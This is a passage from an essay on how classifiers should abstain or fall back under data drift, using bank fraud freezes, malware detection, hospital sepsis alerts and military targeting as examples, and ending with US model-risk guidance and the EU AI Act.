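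A long queue narrows this range. If the bank holds each payment until it is reviewed, and the wait does $40 of harm to an honest customer, review is cheapest only between about 8.5% and 40%.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In normal times, an automatic freeze above 88% would affect about 71 thieves and 4 honest customers. If the bank kept using its old probabilities in case B, the same threshold would freeze 71 thieves and about 6,800 honest customers, all without review, because their scores would be too high for the classifier to abstain.

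### Abstention under drift

Recalibration corrects the probabilities but does little to help a classifier choose which cases to abstain on, because that choice depends on how it ranks cases by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that ordinary recalibration rarely changes this ranking. It compares real classifiers with an ideal one that answers the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. An ideal classifier with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of cases without a mistake. Real classifiers fall short for several reasons, including shifts in the data, a separate problem that recalibration doesn't fix.

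Doku explains why some confidence measures fail under drift. Counting past observations is a good guide to when a system should abstain if it is unsure because it has little data about someone, but a poor guide if the world has changed. A bank might trust its score for Ilse because it has ten years of her payments, but she made none of them during an evacuation. In a test on film ratings split by date, abstaining on more cases sometimes made the remaining decisions worse. This happened three times when abstention was based on counts, the same as when it was random. Measures based on recent activity or on disagreement between several models reduced the number to one or two.

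An abstention rule can work for one kind of change and fail for another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tests a rule that rejects people whose blood-cell measurements differ too much from the training data. When the set of measured markers changed, the rule kept about 60% of the people the classifier had judged correctly and only about 20% of those it had misjudged. When the samples came from a later time, the classifier was wrong about 16% of the time, but the rule kept more than 95% of both groups and so filtered out hardly any errors.

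The largest of these tests concerns malicious Android apps. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) followed 16 combinations of classifier and confidence measure over 30 months, retraining the classifiers each month. They set each threshold so that about 400 apps a month went to analysts, and measured performance on the remaining apps with F1, which combines precision and detection rate.

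- Abstention lowered F1 on the remaining apps in 9 of the 16 combinations, because it removed correctly detected malware faster than it removed errors.
- No combination placed more than a third of a month's errors among its 400 least certain apps.
- The threshold did not keep the workload on target, even though the researchers reset it every month from recent scores. The target averaged 11.7% of apps, but one combination sent 23.6% to analysts, and most sent too few.

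Whether abstention helped depended on the confidence measure. With identical predictions from one classifier, abstention lowered F1 by 13.3 percentage points under one measure and raised it by 4.1 under another. These results come from gradual drift in software, so they don't show how abstention would perform in an evacuation. A sudden shock would probably be harder to handle, because the threshold would have been set using months of calm data.

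According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under any possible shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a willingness to abstain. Some methods can reject an entire new dataset instead of individual cases. A bank using this approach would ignore every score from an evacuated region until the audit is complete. This is cruder than abstaining case by case, but it doesn't require the model to detect its own errors.

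If the system abstains, the bank still needs a default for the payment, such as letting small payments through and holding large ones. It has to choose that default by comparing the same harms and losses.

### Lethal and irreversible uses

The harm from a wrong action often grows with time. Suppose a wrongful freeze does $50 of harm a day, while a correct one prevents a $500 loss however long it lasts. A one-day freeze is then justified if the probability that it is correct is at least 9.1%, but a 30-day freeze requires 75%. After a month, a wrongly frozen customer may also have lost their home, which later repayment can't undo.

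The case for abstention is strongest when the action is killing someone. The break-even rule assumes that the operator knows the probability, but in a war the proxy features can fail within days, and reliable labels may never arrive. Unlike a bank, which can release a frozen account when an audit reveals a mistake, a military can't reverse a strike, and it may never investigate whether the person it killed belonged to the target group.

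The arithmetic gives little support for acting on weak scores. If someone considers killing a civilian ten times as bad as failing to stop a militant, a strike needs a probability of at least 91% that the target is a militant. If the strike will also kill bystanders, their deaths count against it whoever the target is. When those deaths outweigh the harm the strike would prevent, even certainty about the target would not justify it. Many people would reject this way of weighing lives, which is a further reason not to let a threshold decide.

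The law of armed conflict also provides a default. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a person to be considered a civilian when there is doubt about their status, and a classifier that has lost its signal cannot resolve that doubt. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol.

The argument against abstention is that it can lead to deaths too. An attacker whom the military doesn't stop may go on to kill civilians, and commanders without a classifier may still strike, using rumours or hurried judgement that is even less accurate. An enemy that learns that unusual behaviour turns the system off can also provoke a displacement or cut phone lines to disable it.

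This argument has some force while the scores still separate the groups. But it depends on the classifier being better than the judgement that would replace it, and an operator has to show that with evidence from the crisis itself. Once the scores no longer separate the groups, as in case D, acting on them is no better than choosing people at random. The danger that an enemy could trigger the fallback is a reason to keep other intelligence and defences running, but it doesn't justify continuing to strike on the basis of a failed score.

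A possible compromise is to let a classifier raise doubts about a proposed target but never propose one. Even then, commanders might treat the absence of a warning as confirmation, so they would still need independent evidence for each person.

### What to settle before a crisis

During a crisis, staff have little time to argue about who may change the system, so an organisation should decide this in advance. It should first set a numerical trigger. For example, if more than 1.5% of a region's accounts exceed their personal limits, the software could send messages there instead of freezing accounts. A false alarm would cost little, because in normal times messages that stop 60% of frauds would gain about $204,000 across the 6,900 alerts, compared with $183,000 from freezing the accounts above 3.0.

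When the trigger fires, the system should respond more mildly but keep some checks on, because a coordinated attack can look like a shock. Caps and checks on where the money goes can stay in place while staff investigate.

Someone on duty also needs the authority to go further, including at night. Wong and colleagues say that any health system using alerts is responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a governance committee with expertise in both the software and its clinical use, working with the developer on monitoring. A committee is suited to writing the plan, but one named person should be able to carry it out without waiting for a meeting.

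The bank can rehearse by running records from past storms, strikes or lockdowns through its current model and counting how many honest customers each fallback would have affected. It should also test whether it can carry out each fallback. For example, if it sends 309,000 messages and 2% of recipients phone about them, the call centre will receive about 6,200 calls.

The bank should send every affected customer a notice explaining what it has restricted, who made the decision and how to challenge it. The number of staff available to handle appeals limits how many accounts the bank can reasonably freeze. If staff can resolve 300 appeals a day and the bank promises an answer within three days, it should have no more than about 900 disputed freezes open at once.

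Each restriction should also expire automatically unless someone renews it with fresh evidence about that account. The harm from a freeze grows with time, so one that was justified on Monday may not be justified on Friday. If the team is too busy to review it, the user regains access.

The test for leaving the fallback should be stricter than the test for entering it, or the system may switch back and forth. A bank that enters its fallback at 1.5% could wait until the share has stayed below 1.1% for two weeks and an audit shows that precision and missed fraud have returned to their usual levels. It should apply the test separately in each region, because some will recover earlier than others.

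Finally, the bank should review the decisions it made between the start of the shock and the start of the fallback. It can recalculate each probability with what it has since learnt and reverse the actions that no longer meet the break-even rule. It should do this for everyone affected, including people who never appealed, and repay the losses it caused. It should remove the mistaken fraud labels from its records, or it will train the next model on them.

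### US guidance and the EU AI Act

As of December 2026, US model-risk guidance doesn't require a bank to have any of this in place. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US banking agencies issued jointly on 17 April, replaced the guidance that had applied since 2011. It recommends that banks keep monitoring models as clients and market conditions change. Depending on the bank's policy, a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment". An overlay is a manual correction to a model's output, such as the overrides that American Express used in 2020.

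The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against legal violations, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its definition of a model covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A fixed filter like Bank of America's might therefore fall outside the guidance, but the bank's legal duty to investigate theft reports applies whatever software it uses. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

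A bank that has to retrain quickly may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, the guidance recommends explaining the model's limitations to those concerned and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

The EU AI Act contains firmer duties, but the most relevant ones don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses.

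Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system must allow human overseers to interrupt it. An organisation that uses one must suspend it when there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but doesn't prescribe a particular fallback.

These duties don't apply to many of the systems in the earlier examples. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts AI for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's card-fraud model would generally not count as high-risk. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, so software like California's could qualify if an EU country used it. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

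The amendment may still help with fraud models. According to its recitals, it extends the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias in systems that aren't high-risk. A bank might be able to use this to check whether its false alerts fall mainly on one ethnic group, such as refugees from a war.

### Fallbacks on record

The clearest documented case of switching a model off in a crisis is the University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts, which began between three and four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 admission. Wong and colleagues report that the pause spared nurses a large number of alerts, but they didn't measure what happened to patients. The hospital may have lost little, because, as the researchers note, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

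FICO's higher threshold is the best candidate among fraud systems, although its figures for detected fraud are hard to interpret. Bank of America's change from freezes to blocks gave customers a quicker way to regain access, but no figures show how much fraud the change let through. No organisation appears to have published measurements of both the harm its fallback prevented and the losses it allowed.
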